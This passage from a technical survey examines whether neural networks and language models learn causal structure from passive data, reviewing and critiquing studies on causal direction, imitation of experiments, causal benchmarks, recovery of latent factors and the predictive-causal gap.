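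The exceptions were unusually effective because training used about a million images and an extra loss term that trained each on/off unit to encode its digit's size. Standard networks without that term needed many exceptions before their behaviour changed. When 99 percent of digits had matching ink, 10,000 images contained about 300 exceptions. Judged by the shape rule, the networks still got 45 percent of single edits wrong, compared with 50 percent when there were no exceptions. With 60,000 images, or about 1,800 exceptions, the error fell to 15 percent. The number of exceptions seems to matter more than their share, since about 900 of them reduced the error to 26 percent among 30,000 images and to 21 percent among 3,000. It makes sense that the networks needed so many exceptions, because the colour rule still labels roughly 98.5 percent of training images correctly when 99 percent of digits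 have matching ink.

The exceptions are still observational data. They help because they include combinations, such as a large green digit, for which the two rules give different labels, so the colour rule no longer fits perfectly. More varied data can solve the problem with the digits because the image contains everything that the label depends on. It would not solve the more serious problem with the drug. Both hospitals' records already contain every combination of treatment and survival, and a million more patients would not reveal the hidden trait.

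### Assumptions that reveal direction

Either premise of the argument can fail. The second fails when the training data include the results of interventions. In the two-variable normal example from the opening section, observational data favour neither causal direction, but *The relative value of interventional and observational samples* (2026) proves that adding samples in which an experimenter sets one variable can determine the direction. Language models complicate this premise differently, because their training text includes reports of experiments.

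The first premise fails when we can rule out enough of the rival models. A common way to do this is to assume additive noise, meaning that the effect equals some function of the cause plus noise independent of the cause.

Suppose X is uniform between −1 and 1, and Y := X + N, where N is independent of X and also uniform between −1 and 1. At every value of X, Y is spread evenly over an interval of length 2, as the additive-noise assumption requires. An additive-noise model with Y as the cause does not fit, because the errors in predicting X depend on Y. The best prediction of X is Y/2. When Y is 0, X can be anywhere from −1 to 1, so the errors span an interval of length 2. When Y is 1.8, X must lie between 0.8 and 1, so the errors span an interval of length 0.2. Anyone who assumes additive noise can therefore conclude that X is the cause. If X and N are both normal, this evidence disappears,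 because the errors are independent of the input in both directions.

The conclusion is only as good as the assumption. Let V be uniform between −1 and 1 and independent of Y, and let

X := Y/2 + (1 − |Y|/2) × V

If Y has the same distribution as before, this model produces exactly the same data with Y as the cause. Its noise shrinks as Y moves away from zero, at exactly the rate needed to match the first model's data. Many researchers would reject it as a contrived coincidence, and that may be reasonable, but the data don't exclude it. The hierarchy theorem still holds because it concerns all possible models, while the additive-noise assumption excludes models like this one. The method also assumes that there is no hidden common cause.

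Even when the causal direction is identifiable, ordinary training may not use the evidence. A network that minimizes squared error learns to predict y as x in one direction and x as y/2 in the other. The evidence is in the shape of the errors, which this loss does not require the network to represent.

### Inferring direction from training speed

*Causal Direction from Convergence Time* (Tamim, 2026) proposes a way to infer causal direction from ordinary training. It trains one network to predict Y from X and another to predict X from Y, then takes the direction that reaches a fixed loss first as the causal one. The method assumes additive noise and a nonlinear, one-to-one function from cause to effect. Tamim argues that the network's errors approach pure noise in the causal direction, while in the reverse direction their spread keeps varying with the input, which should slow training.

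On simulated data with a sine or exponential function, the method found the correct causal direction in all 60 runs, across six combinations of architecture and training algorithm. With a cubic function, it was right in 26 of 30 runs when Tamim rescaled both variables to the same variance, but in only 6 without rescaling. It fails for linear relationships with normal noise, as any method must. The results are inconsistent for Y = X² + noise, where the function is not one-to-one. Tamim counts all 30 runs of one experiment as correct "for wrong reasons", but reports that the method chose the wrong direction in all ten runs of another.

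The theoretical case is weak. Tamim offers a proof that errors stay correlated with the input in the reverse direction, but it compares an imperfect reverse network with a forward network that has nearly finished learning. An imperfect forward network can also have correlated errors, and at the optimum the errors are uncorrelated with the input in both directions. The proof also depends on the lowest achievable loss being higher in the reverse direction, which Tamim asserts but does not derive.

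A counterexample shows that this claim can be false. Suppose nearly all values of X fall in two narrow clusters, around −5 and 5, and the function moves the clusters to −1 and 1 but has a slope of 1 inside each. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 and both variables rescaled, the lowest possible loss is about 0.009 in the causal direction and 0.0004 in the reverse. Only the reverse network can reach a target loss between these values, so the method picks the wrong cause.

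Tamim also reports 96 percent accuracy on 108 real pairs of variables with known causal direction, compared with a reported 63 percent for an established method based on additive noise. But most of the underlying scores are too close to zero to be clear-cut, meaning that the two networks took about equally long to train. To reach the target loss, a network must explain 95 percent of the variance. When a pair is too noisy for that, both networks run until the step limit and the score is exactly zero, so training speed can't have produced a correct answer for that pair.

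The simulated results may reflect a real tendency for some kinds of function. They are consistent with the impossibility argument, because the method relies on assumptions about noise and function that exclude rival models. The evidence for the causal direction comes from a researcher's comparison of two training runs and is in neither network, so success would not show that either network had learned the direction.

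### Built-in preferences

When several causal models fit the data equally well, a trained network still gives an answer about each intervention. Its architecture, starting parameters and training algorithm influence which answer it gives. The resulting tendency to learn some solutions rather than others is called *inductive bias*. In the coloured-digit experiment where ink colour matched the labels perfectly, shape and colour fitted the data equally well, and inductive bias led the networks to rely on colour.

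The theorem does not rule out that a network's bias happens to favour the true cause. With pure red and green ink, the shape rule and the colour rule disagree on half of all single edits. A learner that always favours shape makes no errors if shape determines the labels, and is wrong on 50 percent of edits if colour does. These error rates are reversed for a learner that always favours colour, while one that picks a rule by tossing a coin has an expected error of 25 percent either way. All three satisfy the lower bound, which concerns the worst case among models that fit the data. If most real labels depend on shape, the first learner will usually be right about interventions without having seen one. The hierarchy theorem therefore implies that a network's accuracy on observational data is no evidence that it has the causes right, but not that it must have them wrong.

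Agreement between networks is not good evidence either. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that as networks grow and train on more data, their internal representations become more alike and approach a shared statistical model of reality. Thomas objects that even a perfect statistical model would not determine the effects of interventions, and attributes the convergence to similarities in how networks are trained. The coloured digits support the first point on a small scale. All five networks trained with perfectly matching ink came to use colour, and they agreed because they shared a bias that would have been wrong in a world where shape mattered.

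Interventions can reveal such a bias quickly. In the version with pure red and green ink, each of the three digits had four possible rules: shape, colour, both together, or either one. Images with matching ink could not distinguish between the 64 resulting combinations, however many images there were. Khanzadeh and colleagues designed an elimination procedure that uses interventions changing the shape or colour of at most two digits. For each image, it needed no more than six of these interventions to certify the network's response to all the others.

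## Language models and text that records interventions

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word of a text. It learns passively, since it takes no actions during training. But the argument that observational data cannot settle causal questions applies only if the data themselves are observational, and text often isn't. The sentence "we pumped air out of the jar and the barometer's needle fell" reports an intervention and its result, even though the model did not carry out the intervention.

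One data-generating process produces the weather, and another produces sentences about it. Text is an observational sample from the second process, so the causal hierarchy theorem still limits what a model can infer about interventions on writing, such as what people would write if someone banned a word. But the text may report the results of interventions on the weather.

The same is true of the drug that looks beneficial in hospital records but lowers survival. If a published trial gives the survival rates with and without the drug, a model can learn them by learning to predict the words of the report. It is harder to tell whether a model can do more with such text than repeat it.

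### Learning to experiment by imitation

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that passive data can teach a method for finding causes. For example, the data might show an expert who sets each variable in turn, watches what changes, and then uses the findings to reach a goal. Setting the variables and watching the results is a fixed routine, so it is easy to copy. An agent that copies it on an unfamiliar system collects its own interventional data, so the limits on observational data no longer apply.

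The test used five variables, A to E, connected by a new random causal graph in each episode. The agent had five steps to explore. At each step it could set one variable to −4 or 4 and see all the values before and after. It then received a cue naming the variable to make as large as possible. During training the agent only learned to predict the expert's actions and took none itself.

The training episodes used 1,277 graph structures. D did not affect E in any of them, even indirectly, though a common cause could make the two correlated. In the test graphs, E depended mainly on D. To succeed, the agent had to run experiments that revealed an effect no training example contained, and then exploit it. It earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices were also closer to the optimal ones than to those of any of four simpler strategies, including repeating whichever action had produced the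 highest value and picking the variable most correlated with the goal.

In further experiments, the agent's reward fell sharply when it could only watch the system during the exploration phase. It did less well on new graphs when trained on 428 structures, and poorly when trained on 195. Agents trained on linear systems still earned over 75 percent of the best possible reward on nonlinear ones. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered, and the agent learned to experiment on exactly those five, even when that combination had not appeared in training.

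So the agent learned the method by imitation, then used its own experiments to learn the facts about each new graph. This is consistent with Pearl's claim that interventional facts cannot come from passive observation alone, but it undercuts the conclusion that a passively trained system can never handle interventions.

### What explanations add

In a second environment the agent saw images of objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. One feature was secretly "correct", and picking up an object that was unique in that feature earned a reward. The agent could use a magic wand to make an object unique in some feature, then pick it up to test that feature. After three such trials it lost the wand and had to choose among objects that were each unique in a different feature.

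Imitation also worked here, including on new combinations of features and harder starting arrangements. But the agents learned much better when they also had to predict short explanations, such as a sentence stating that shape was the feature that mattered.

Explanations also resolved an ambiguity like the one in the coloured digits, where ink colour and shape gave the same labels. Lampinen and colleagues trained agents on episodes in which the rewarded object was unique in colour, shape and texture. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape later chose the object with the unique shape, and those that had learned to predict explanations about texture chose by texture. The rewards fitted every rule equally well, so the explanations determined which rule the agents followed, and presumably would have done so even if the explanations had been wrong.

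The language model in the study was Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and had been trained only to predict the next word. Its prompt contained four written examples of the game, in which only two of the three features were correct. In the test game, the third feature was correct. Chinchilla could solve this game when the examples included explanations and step-by-step reasoning, but not without them. It still performed far above chance when the final choice included an unexpected fourth object.

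This is weaker evidence than the results with the agents. The researchers picked each prompt from ten candidates by its score on 20 games with the two familiar features. The examples also demonstrated experiments in a fixed order of colour, shape, then texture, and Chinchilla seems to have followed that routine more than it designed an experiment. It did drastically worse when texture was the held-out feature and the expert in the examples stopped experimenting as soon as it found the answer, so that the prompt never showed a test of texture.

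Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that their causal graphs were small and had no loops, and that they built the agents' inputs and outputs to fit each environment. They don't claim that passive learning is as good as active learning, or that hidden common causes stop being a problem. Their conclusion applies to data that show an expert intervening and may also include explanations.

### Confusion that scaling might not remove

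Large models could still mistake a correlation for a causal effect, an error called *causal confusion*. The argument that more data won't fix this relies on hidden variables. Suppose people wear shorts and buy ice cream when it is sunny, but the records leave out the weather. People in shorts buy ice cream on 90 percent of sunny days and 10 percent of other days. In a town where 80 percent of shorts-wearing days are sunny, someone in shorts buys ice cream 74 percent of the time. In a town where only 30 percent are sunny, the figure is 34 percent. A model trained on equal numbers of such records from both towns will predict 54 percent, which is wrong for each. More records from the same towns don't help unless they show which town they came from. A shop that uses the model to make decisions may also wrongly conclude that handing out shorts would increase ice cream sales.

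A related problem arises when the model itself chooses the action. In the hospital whose doctors were good at choosing patients, the word "treated" in a record is a sign that the patient had the favourable hidden trait. If a model trained on these records recommends treatment, writes "treated" and continues predicting, it will predict survival as though a doctor had made the choice, even though its own choice is not evidence of the trait. Lampinen and colleagues discuss earlier theoretical work which concluded that, for this reason, imitating an expert is not enough in general. Their agents on the five-variable graphs largely avoid the problem because the expert bases its decisions on experiments whose results the agent also sees.

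One reply to the argument about scaling is that text rarely lacks every clue to the weather. It mentions the month, the town or the heat, and inferring the hidden variable from such clues can help a model predict well. But passive data may not be enough to confirm that the model has inferred the right variable. Discovering a hidden cause usually requires either an intervention or some record of where each piece of data came from.

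Another reply is that people learn most of their science from books, and few have ever run a controlled trial. Text contains the correlation between wearing shorts and eating ice cream, but also plenty of discussion of why such correlations mislead. A model can learn both, which should improve its predictions. Sceptics answer that human readers spent their childhoods dropping and pushing things, and that this experience may be what lets them understand the books. They add that writing correctly about causation doesn't show that a model uses the same knowledge when it makes a decision.

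Researchers also disagree about whether further training would fix the problem. A model that learns from the results of its own actions could stop relying on misleading correlations. But further training that consists only of predicting newer data could replace the old misleading correlations with new ones.

The argument holds whenever the input lacks the necessary clue. But it includes no estimate of how often this happens in ordinary text, and it doesn't rule out a model that uses shorts to predict ice cream sales while correctly denying that shorts cause them.

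### The causal parrots objection

*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) accepts that text contains causal facts but argues that language models merely recite them. A researcher could measure altitude and temperature in many places and infer that altitude lowers temperature. A language model can pick up the same conclusion from an encyclopedia, along with false claims from less reliable pages.

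Zečević and colleagues formalise this with a *meta* structural causal model, whose observational data contain answers to interventional questions about another model. For example, a country's chocolate consumption is correlated with its number of Nobel laureates, but data on these two alone do not show whether eating more chocolate would produce more laureates. A text can settle this by stating that their only link is a common cause, such as national wealth. Zečević and colleagues call this a "loop hole" in the causal hierarchy theorem, because the training data contain the missing assumptions.

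"Causal Parrots" conjectures that a language model answers a causal question correctly only when the fact appeared in its training data and repeating it minimises the training error. Proving this would require identifying the process that produced the causal statements, showing that these statements are the best answers by the measure used in training, and showing that models do give them. The paper considers the first two steps infeasible or nearly so and tests only the third, so its evidence is much weaker than its claim that language models "cannot be causal".

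GPT-3 answered 45 percent of 20 simple causal questions correctly, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. Always answering "yes" would have scored 75 percent. GPT-4 answered all 20 correctly, but the questions may have been in its training data.

Part of the objection is about what counts as understanding. Zečević and colleagues suggest that learning a causal fact from measurements counts as understanding it, but reading the result doesn't. By that standard, most people don't understand that smoking causes cancer, because they read it or were told. The paper's formal account is less strict. It treats a model as causal with respect to a question if the model gives the right interventional answer, wherever that answer came from.

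A narrower version of the objection can be tested. A model that only recites should fail on causal systems that nobody has described, and its answers should change when meaningless names replace familiar ones. If a model reasons from the structure of the problem, its answers should depend on that structure and not on the names, and it should identify questions that the given information can't settle.

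The cleanest tests use training data that the researchers control. Lampinen and colleagues' agents used an effect of D on E that appeared nowhere in their training, so they were not reciting it. In *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025), transformers (the type of network behind most language models) used examples in the prompt to work out what Y would have been in a particular case if X had been different. This ability depended partly on varied training data. Neither result shows what a model trained on ordinary web text does.

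### Training on short causal chains

In *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training*, Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer (67 million parameters) from scratch on one rule of causal reasoning: if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. The training set had about 175,000 examples of the form "X causes Y. Y causes Z. Does X cause Z? Yes," with chains of three to six variables. The variable names were random strings of one to three characters, so the model could not answer from memorized facts about the world.

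One version was trained only on chains whose arrows all pointed forward. Another was trained on a mixture in which about 42,000 examples had some arrows reversed at random. The table compares their accuracy on altered chains with that of GPT-4, which was prompted without examples. Guessing would score 50 percent.

| Test | Trained on forward chains only | Trained on the mixture | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
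| Forward chain, 7 variables | 99% | 98% | 95% |
| Forward chain, 15 variables | 87% | 66% | 89% |
| Some arrows reversed, 7 variables | 61% | 93% | 98% |
| Some arrows reversed, 15 variables | 53% | 73% | 86% |
| All arrows reversed, 6 variables | 13% | 91% | 92% |
| Longer names, 9 variables | 93% | 69% | 100% |

The first version scores well on long forward chains, but its 13 percent on reversed chains is far below chance. It had apparently learned that whatever the text mentions first causes whatever it mentions later, which is always true of forward chains. This is a shortcut, like ink colour in the coloured digits, and training on varied examples removed most of it. The mixture's 91 percent shows less generalisation than it seems to, because reversing arrows at random sometimes reverses all of them, and a similar training set contained about 12,000 fully reversed chains.

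The result also depends on how the network represents word order, and no version did well on every test. The versions in the table receive no explicit signal of each word's position. With a common type of position signal, the network trained on the mixture reached 98 percent on reversed chains but fell to 48 percent on longer names.

These networks learned a rule more general than a list of memorised answers, but it would work equally well with "is taller than" in place of "causes". The experiment therefore tests whether they can apply a stated rule to stated relations, not whether they can find causes in data.

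The training also helped a larger model on a harder task. Vashishtha and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on similar examples, then asked it to judge causal claims from descriptions of correlations. Its F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses, rose from 0.18 to 0.37, above GPT-4's 0.29. Its accuracy rose only from 67 to 70 percent.

### Changing the names

Yu and Zhou (2026), in *Caliper*, took existing causal questions and replaced the variable names with placeholders such as X₁, so that names like "smoking" and "cancer" could no longer hint at the answer. Many of the questions supply a few probabilities and ask, for instance, whether drinking coffee makes an alarm more likely to ring. On the interventional questions of this kind, the average accuracy of nine large open-weight models fell from 64.2 to 57.5 percent, compared with about 50 percent for guessing.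 Five smaller models lost a similar amount. Their accuracy fell most on topics with strong real-world associations, by 21 points for vaccines and 12 for smoking, but rose on questions about water.

Yu and Zhou conclude that such models show little sign of structural causal reasoning once the names are gone. The pattern across topics does suggest that the models lean on familiar associations, but three features of the study limit the conclusion:

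- The models had to answer at once, without working anything out. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, lost only 3.2 points on the same questions.
- The replacement sometimes damaged the question. In the coffee example, the probabilities still concern people who "drink coffee", while the question asks about "X₂ coffee". Another printed example ends up asking about the wrong variable.
- The largest losses, of about 30 and 18 points, came from two sets of questions about everyday causes and effects. These supply no probabilities, so replacing the nouns removes the very facts needed for the answer. People would do worse as well.

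Some of the loss may have nothing to do with causation. *Vernier* (2026) cites a finding that renaming variables lowers language models' mathematics scores by several points. In *CCRV-Bench* (2026), replacing the names of objects with symbols also moderately lowered the causal accuracy of models that take images as well as text.

### New causal problems for current models

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) generates new problems to keep models from reciting answers they have already seen. A program draws a random structural causal model, produces data from it, and has a language model write a matching story. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate. Soil permeability, which nobody has measured, affects both whether they irrigate and how fast the soil erodes. The model under test can write and run code, and must either answer a causal question or say that the information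 does not determine an answer.

All twelve models tested, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, could extract the causal graph from the story almost perfectly. They differed much more in judging what could be inferred from the graph. On the harder of two exams, 22 tasks asked for an effect that was not identifiable. Over three runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly declined to answer these tasks every time, Claude Fable 5.1 did so 86 percent of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 36 percent.

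Changing the story and the variable names, but nothing else in the problem, made little difference to the models' answers. This change was milder than Yu and Zhou's because the new names were still meaningful words. Even so, the best models are clearly doing more than repeating causal statements from their training text, because no text describes these particular systems. They may well have learned the general rules from textbooks, as human analysts do. It is harder to say how much of the skill comes from passive training, because developers now also train many models on the results of the models' own actions.

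The most common reasoning error was to claim that an effect is identifiable when it isn't, usually in problems like the one about irrigation. The subsidy in that problem is an *instrument*, meaning that it changes how much farmers irrigate and affects erosion only through irrigation. Textbooks often use an instrument to estimate an effect despite a hidden common cause, but this requires an assumption beyond the causal graph, such as that irrigation adds the same amount of erosion on every field.

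## Whether prediction recovers the hidden factors behind the data

A photograph of a mug depends on the mug's size, its position, the camera angle and the lighting. These are the image's latent factors. A network trained to name objects never receives the factors' values, yet researchers can often read them out of its activations with a linear probe. A recent theory gives conditions under which this should happen, and it is the strongest theoretical argument that ordinary training recovers part of the data-generating process.

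An older negative result constrains the theory. Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning*, recall that nobody can recover the factors from images alone without some knowledge of how the images arise. Suppose each image depends on two independent standard normal factors, plotted as a point in a plane. If we rotate every point around the origin by an angle that grows with its distance from the origin, the new coordinates are also independent and standard normal, and a suitably adjusted generator would produce exactly the same images from them. But no linear function can recover the original factors from these new coordinates. Class labels can help because they carry information about how the factors differ between classes.

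### Recovering factors from labels

Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*, assume that each image arises in three steps:

1. A random draw picks a class c, with all classes equally likely. Each class has a typical combination of factor values, which is a vector v_c of length 1 with d coordinates.
2. A second draw picks the factor values z of this particular image from a cloud around v_c. The values lie on a sphere, and their probability density is proportional to exp(κ v_c · z), where κ sets how tight the cloud is.
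3. A fixed function g turns the factor values into the image, x = g(z). It can be very complicated, but different factor values must always give different images.

There must also be at least d + 1 classes, spread out enough to differ in every direction.

The network consists of an encoder f, which turns the image x into d numbers, and a linear classifier, which gives each class c a score, w_c · f(x), and converts the scores into probabilities. Training minimizes cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, which is low when the network gives the correct class a high probability. The theorem is that in any network with the lowest possible loss, f(g(z)) is a linear function of z, so the encoder has undone g apart from a linear transformation.

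The proof is short. Cross-entropy is lowest when the network's class probabilities equal the true ones. For two classes a and b, the logarithm of the ratio of the network's probabilities is (w_a − w_b) · f(x). By step 2, the logarithm of the true ratio is κ(v_a − v_b) · z. At the lowest loss, therefore,

(w_a − w_b) · f(g(z)) = κ(v_a − v_b) · z

for every pair of classes. The right-hand side is a linear measurement of the factors. With d + 1 well-spread classes, there are enough such measurements to solve for all d coordinates, which makes f(g(z)) linear in z.

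"Up to a linear transformation" means the network may mix the factors, but only by adding and subtracting multiples of them. If the factors are size and brightness, one unit might compute 2 × size + brightness and another size − brightness. Neither unit represents a single factor, but a linear probe can recover both factors. Adding the two units' outputs and dividing by 3 gives the size.

Reizinger and colleagues first proved a version of this result for DIET, a method that uses no class labels. DIET gives every training image its own label and trains the network to identify which image a cropped or recoloured copy came from, a task called instance discrimination. At the lowest loss, the classifier's weights are identical for any two images of the same class, so the network recovers the classes without being given them. DIET already uses cross-entropy loss, so giving all mugs the label "mug"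 turns it into ordinary classification, and the proof still works when images share labels. The ordinary version is more plausible, because the DIET version assumes that altered copies of one photograph vary as much as different members of its class do.

### Tests on simulated and real images

On simulated data, Reizinger and colleagues measured how much of the variance in the hidden factors a linear function of the trained encoder's output could explain. Each later row of the table changes one thing about the set-up in the first row.

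| Simulated data | Variance recovered |
|---|---|
| 5 factors, 100 classes, κ = 10 | 99.8% |
| 10 classes | 97.5% |
| 20 factors | 82.1% |
| Much tighter classes (κ = 50) | 65.5% |
| Classes with heavier tails (Laplace distribution) | 85.4% |

Only the data in the last row violate the theorem's assumptions. In the row with tight classes, the assumptions hold but training did not reach the optimum. Reizinger and colleagues suggest that tight classes are so easy to tell apart that rough features bring the loss close to its minimum, after which training stalls. A real classifier could likewise be almost perfectly accurate without recovering all the factors. Recovery barely fell even when random labels replaced 80 percent of the correct ones.

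They then trained networks to classify the object in standard image datasets with known factors. In Shapes 3D, a dataset of rendered scenes, linear estimates of the object's size had a correlation of 0.21 with its true size when made from the pixels and 0.99 when made from a convolutional network (a common type of image network). In photographs of a real robot arm, the correlation for horizontal position rose from 0.14 to 0.83.

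The theorem doesn't fully explain these results. Shapes 3D contains every combination of shape and size, so the category carries no information about size, and a network could reach the lowest loss while discarding it. The trained network kept size, probably because of its architecture and training, which the theorem does not cover.

Nobody knows the true factors behind natural photographs. Reizinger and colleagues used ImageNet-X, in which people have marked how photographs from the large ImageNet collection differ from typical ones, for instance in pose or brightness. Linear classifiers could predict most of these marks significantly better than chance from the second-to-last layer of two networks trained on ImageNet. They could also predict some marks, such as "darker" and "brighter", from untrained networks or raw pixels. Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge that the marks are probably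 not the true latent factors. The experiment supports the claim that trained networks make human-recognisable properties easy to read out, but it is weaker evidence that they recover the factors that produced the images.

### Assumptions that natural data may break

The assumption that all classes are equally common is unrealistic for most datasets, but it doesn't matter here. Zhou and Klindt (2026) point out in *Complete or Sparse* that unequal class frequencies only add a constant to each class's score. Their version of the theorem directly assumes the condition the proof needs, that the logarithm of the ratio between any two class probabilities is a linear function of the factors.

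This requirement can easily fail. Suppose a factor z is normally distributed with mean 0 in two classes, with variance 1 in the first and variance 4 in the second. The log of the first density divided by the second is ln 2 − (3/8)z². An optimal classifier therefore needs only z² and can treat z = 2 and z = −2 as the same, so it may be impossible to recover the sign of z from its activations.

Other assumptions are also doubtful for photographs:

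- Different factor values must give different images. A photograph of the front of a mug is the same whether or not the back is cracked.
- The factors must have the right geometry. An object that rotates through 360 degrees returns to its starting pose, which doesn't fit the assumed sphere of factor values, and Reizinger and colleagues mention pose as a likely exception.
- The classes must differ in every factor. Zhou and Klindt prove that the loss determines only the part of the factors on which the class probabilities depend. The network may keep the rest, drop it or encode it in some nonlinear way.
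- The layer must be wide enough. If it has fewer dimensions than the part of the factors that matters for the labels, the best encoder is generally nonlinear. In a simulation with eight relevant dimensions, nonlinear encoders beat linear ones at widths of two, four and six, and both were nearly perfect at eight and ten.

The theorem also concerns classification. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) examines whether next-word prediction recovers hidden factors. It models text as generated by hidden concepts, which requires assumptions about how words depend on those concepts.

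### Factors without arrows

Even if all the assumptions hold and a network recovers every factor, it may not have learned how the factors influence each other. In Reizinger and colleagues' model, the class determines the distribution of all the factors at once, and there are no arrows between them, so the theorem can't imply that a network recovers such arrows.

Adding causal arrows between the model's factors wouldn't fix this. If the factors were altitude and temperature, an arrow in either direction could produce the same images and labels, as with the two normal variables in the opening section. Training would then produce the same network, and even accurate probes wouldn't show which way the arrow points or whether the network uses the factors.

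Zhou and Klindt prove linear recovery of the factors both when the class label causes the factors and when the factors cause the label. Reizinger and colleagues assume the first direction, while Ahuja and colleagues think the second is more natural when people label finished images. Covering both cases makes the result more general, but it also means that successful recovery is no evidence about the causal direction.

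The recovered factors may also be mixed together. If one unit computes 2 × size + brightness, it makes little sense to ask what in the world causes that unit's value. Separating the factors takes more assumptions. Ahuja and colleagues require the components of the representation to be independent of each other, and they prove that this can isolate the individual factors if the true factors are also independent. But factors that cause one another are usually dependent, so this method works best when there are no causal relations between the factors. They treat finding those relations as a separate task for methods designed to learn causal structure.

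### Testing for causal relations between attributes

Wang and Boddeti (2022), in *Do learned representations respect causal relationships?*, looked for causal relations in trained image networks. They trained a separate network to predict each attribute, such as whether a person's mouth is open, and recorded the activations just before its final classifier. They then tested whether the activations for two attributes were statistically related as one would expect if the first attribute caused the second, the second caused the first, or neither caused the other.

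The test was a neural network, NCINet, trained on synthetic pairs of vectors with known causal relations. It uses statistical traces of causal direction, including the fact that predicting an effect from its cause tends to produce less error than predicting the cause from the effect. When the synthetic pairs came from a type of function absent from its training data, NCINet chose the correct one of the three answers 75 percent of the time on average, compared with about 71 percent for the best existing method.

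Wang and Boddeti designed causal graphs for pairs of attributes, drew labels from them, and selected matching images to obtain data with known relations. They did this for floor and wall colour in Shapes 3D, and for forehead visibility and open mouths in a collection of face photographs. Some graphs included a hidden common cause. They then divided the networks' activations into subsets and counted how often the relation found in a subset matched the designed one. The match was close in most cases. It improved during training and worsened when the networks overfitted, or adapted too closely to their training images.

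The result was much weaker on unselected images. In the original face photographs, another statistical method suggested that smiling has a weak effect on whether the eyes are visible. About 20 percent of the subsets indicated the same effect, and the rest indicated no causal relation. Wang and Boddeti say that all the methods they tried perform poorly when causal relations are weak.

Even the strong results have a simpler explanation than learned causal structure. If two networks predict two attributes accurately, their activations will reflect the joint distribution of the labels, including any statistical trace of causal direction. This would also explain why the match improved with training and fell with overfitting. The networks were separate, so neither had to represent a relation between the two attributes, and nobody intervened on an attribute or edited an activation. The designed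 arrows also came only from the choice of images, not from physical mechanisms, so repainting the floor in one of the scenes would not change the wall, even though floor colour was designed to "affect" wall colour.

### The predictive-causal gap

*The Predictive-Causal Gap* (Liu, 2026) argues instead that prediction can lead a network away from the variables that matter. It divides the world into a "system" s, which a modeller cares about, and an "environment" e, which is everything else. If the environment is easier to predict, Liu argues, a network trained for prediction will represent it instead of the system.

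The main example has two variables that change at each time step:

s_next = 0.05s − 0.90e + noise

e_next = 0.98e + noise

The noise has variance 0.05 for s and 0.10 for e. An encoder compresses both variables into one number, y = w₁s + w₂e, with w₁² + w₂² = 1. The loss is the mean squared error of the best linear prediction of the next y from the current one. An encoder's angle is 0 degrees when y = s and 90 degrees when y = e. The lowest loss, about 0.074, is at 43.7 degrees, while the system-only encoder, at 0 degrees, has a loss of 0.174.

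Liu then trained neural encoders on 539 systems of this kind, with five runs each. Liu measured each encoder's "causal fidelity", the share of its sensitivity that goes to the system, which is 1 if the encoder responds only to s and 0 if it responds only to e. The mean was 0.49, and only 2.5 percent of runs exceeded 0.70. Liu concludes that prediction alone does not recover causal structure and that larger models will not fix this.

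The term "causal fidelity" is misleading here, because the score measures how far an encoder concentrates on the variable the modeller has chosen. In the example, the system variable s depends mainly on the environment variable e. Raising e by 1 lowers the next value of s by 0.90, whereas raising s by 1 increases it by only 0.05. An encoder with perfect fidelity would therefore leave out the main cause of the variable it is meant to model. Liu's supplement reports that the best one-number encoder for predicting the next value of s is at 86.8 degrees, which means it consists almost entirely of e.

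The conflict also depends on compressing two variables into one number, since an encoder with two outputs could keep both s and e. Liu argues that extra capacity cannot close the gap, but considers only encoders that can compute more functions, still with one output. Zhou and Klindt's result about narrow layers suggests that the number of outputs matters.

### How the encoder lowers its loss

The most serious problem is that an encoder can reduce the loss by making its output vary less. In the example, s is close to −0.9 times the previous value of e, and e changes slowly, so s and e nearly cancel when added in similar amounts, as they are in the encoder at 43.7 degrees. The next table compares this encoder with others, using Liu's equations. The last column shows how much of the next output's variance the current output predicts.

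| Encoder | Variance of output | Loss | Share predictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| System only (0°) | 2.31 | 0.174 | 92.5% |
| Environment only (90°) | 2.53 | 0.100 | 96.0% |
| Lowest loss (43.7°) | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.2% |
| Most predictable (−61.5°) | 4.44 | 0.117 | 97.4% |

The "optimal" encoder has the lowest loss because its output hardly varies, and almost none of the remaining variation is predictable. Contrary to Liu's theorem, its weight on the system s (0.72) is larger than its weight on the environment e (0.69). If we hold the variance of the output fixed, the best encoder has weights of 0.48 on s and −0.88 on e. The environment then has the larger weight, so part of Liu's point holds. But the output of the system-only encoder is nearly as predictable, at 92.5 percent compared with 97.4 percent.

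The linear encoders' weights have a fixed total length, but Liu describes no comparable limit for the neural encoders, which could therefore reduce their loss by shrinking their output. Dividing the output by 10 divides the loss by 100, and a constant output has a loss of zero. Liu reports that the neural encoders' loss was 99.3 percent below that of the best linear encoder and interprets this as better prediction, but shrinking the linear encoder's output to a twelfth of its size would reduce its loss by the same percentage. If the networks did shrink their outputs, a mean fidelity near 0.5 would be weak evidence of what prediction favours, because networks with random parameters should also respond about equally to both inputs on average.

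This also weakens Liu's extension of the argument to language models, whose loss depends on real words that the model cannot change. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) notes that when a representation collapses, the loss for predicting the representation falls to zero, but the loss for predicting words rises to what a model would get using only overall word frequencies.

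Some of the reported numbers also conflict with the set-up. The stated limit on how strongly e may affect s would exclude the two-variable example and the systems listed with the highest and lowest fidelity. In an extension with 100 environment variables, Liu reports that the best encoder barely depends on the system and has a loss 1.17 lower than the system-only encoder. But with the stated parameters, the variance of the system is at most about 0.35, so the system-only encoder's loss can't be high enough for a gap that large.

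### Errors after an environment shift

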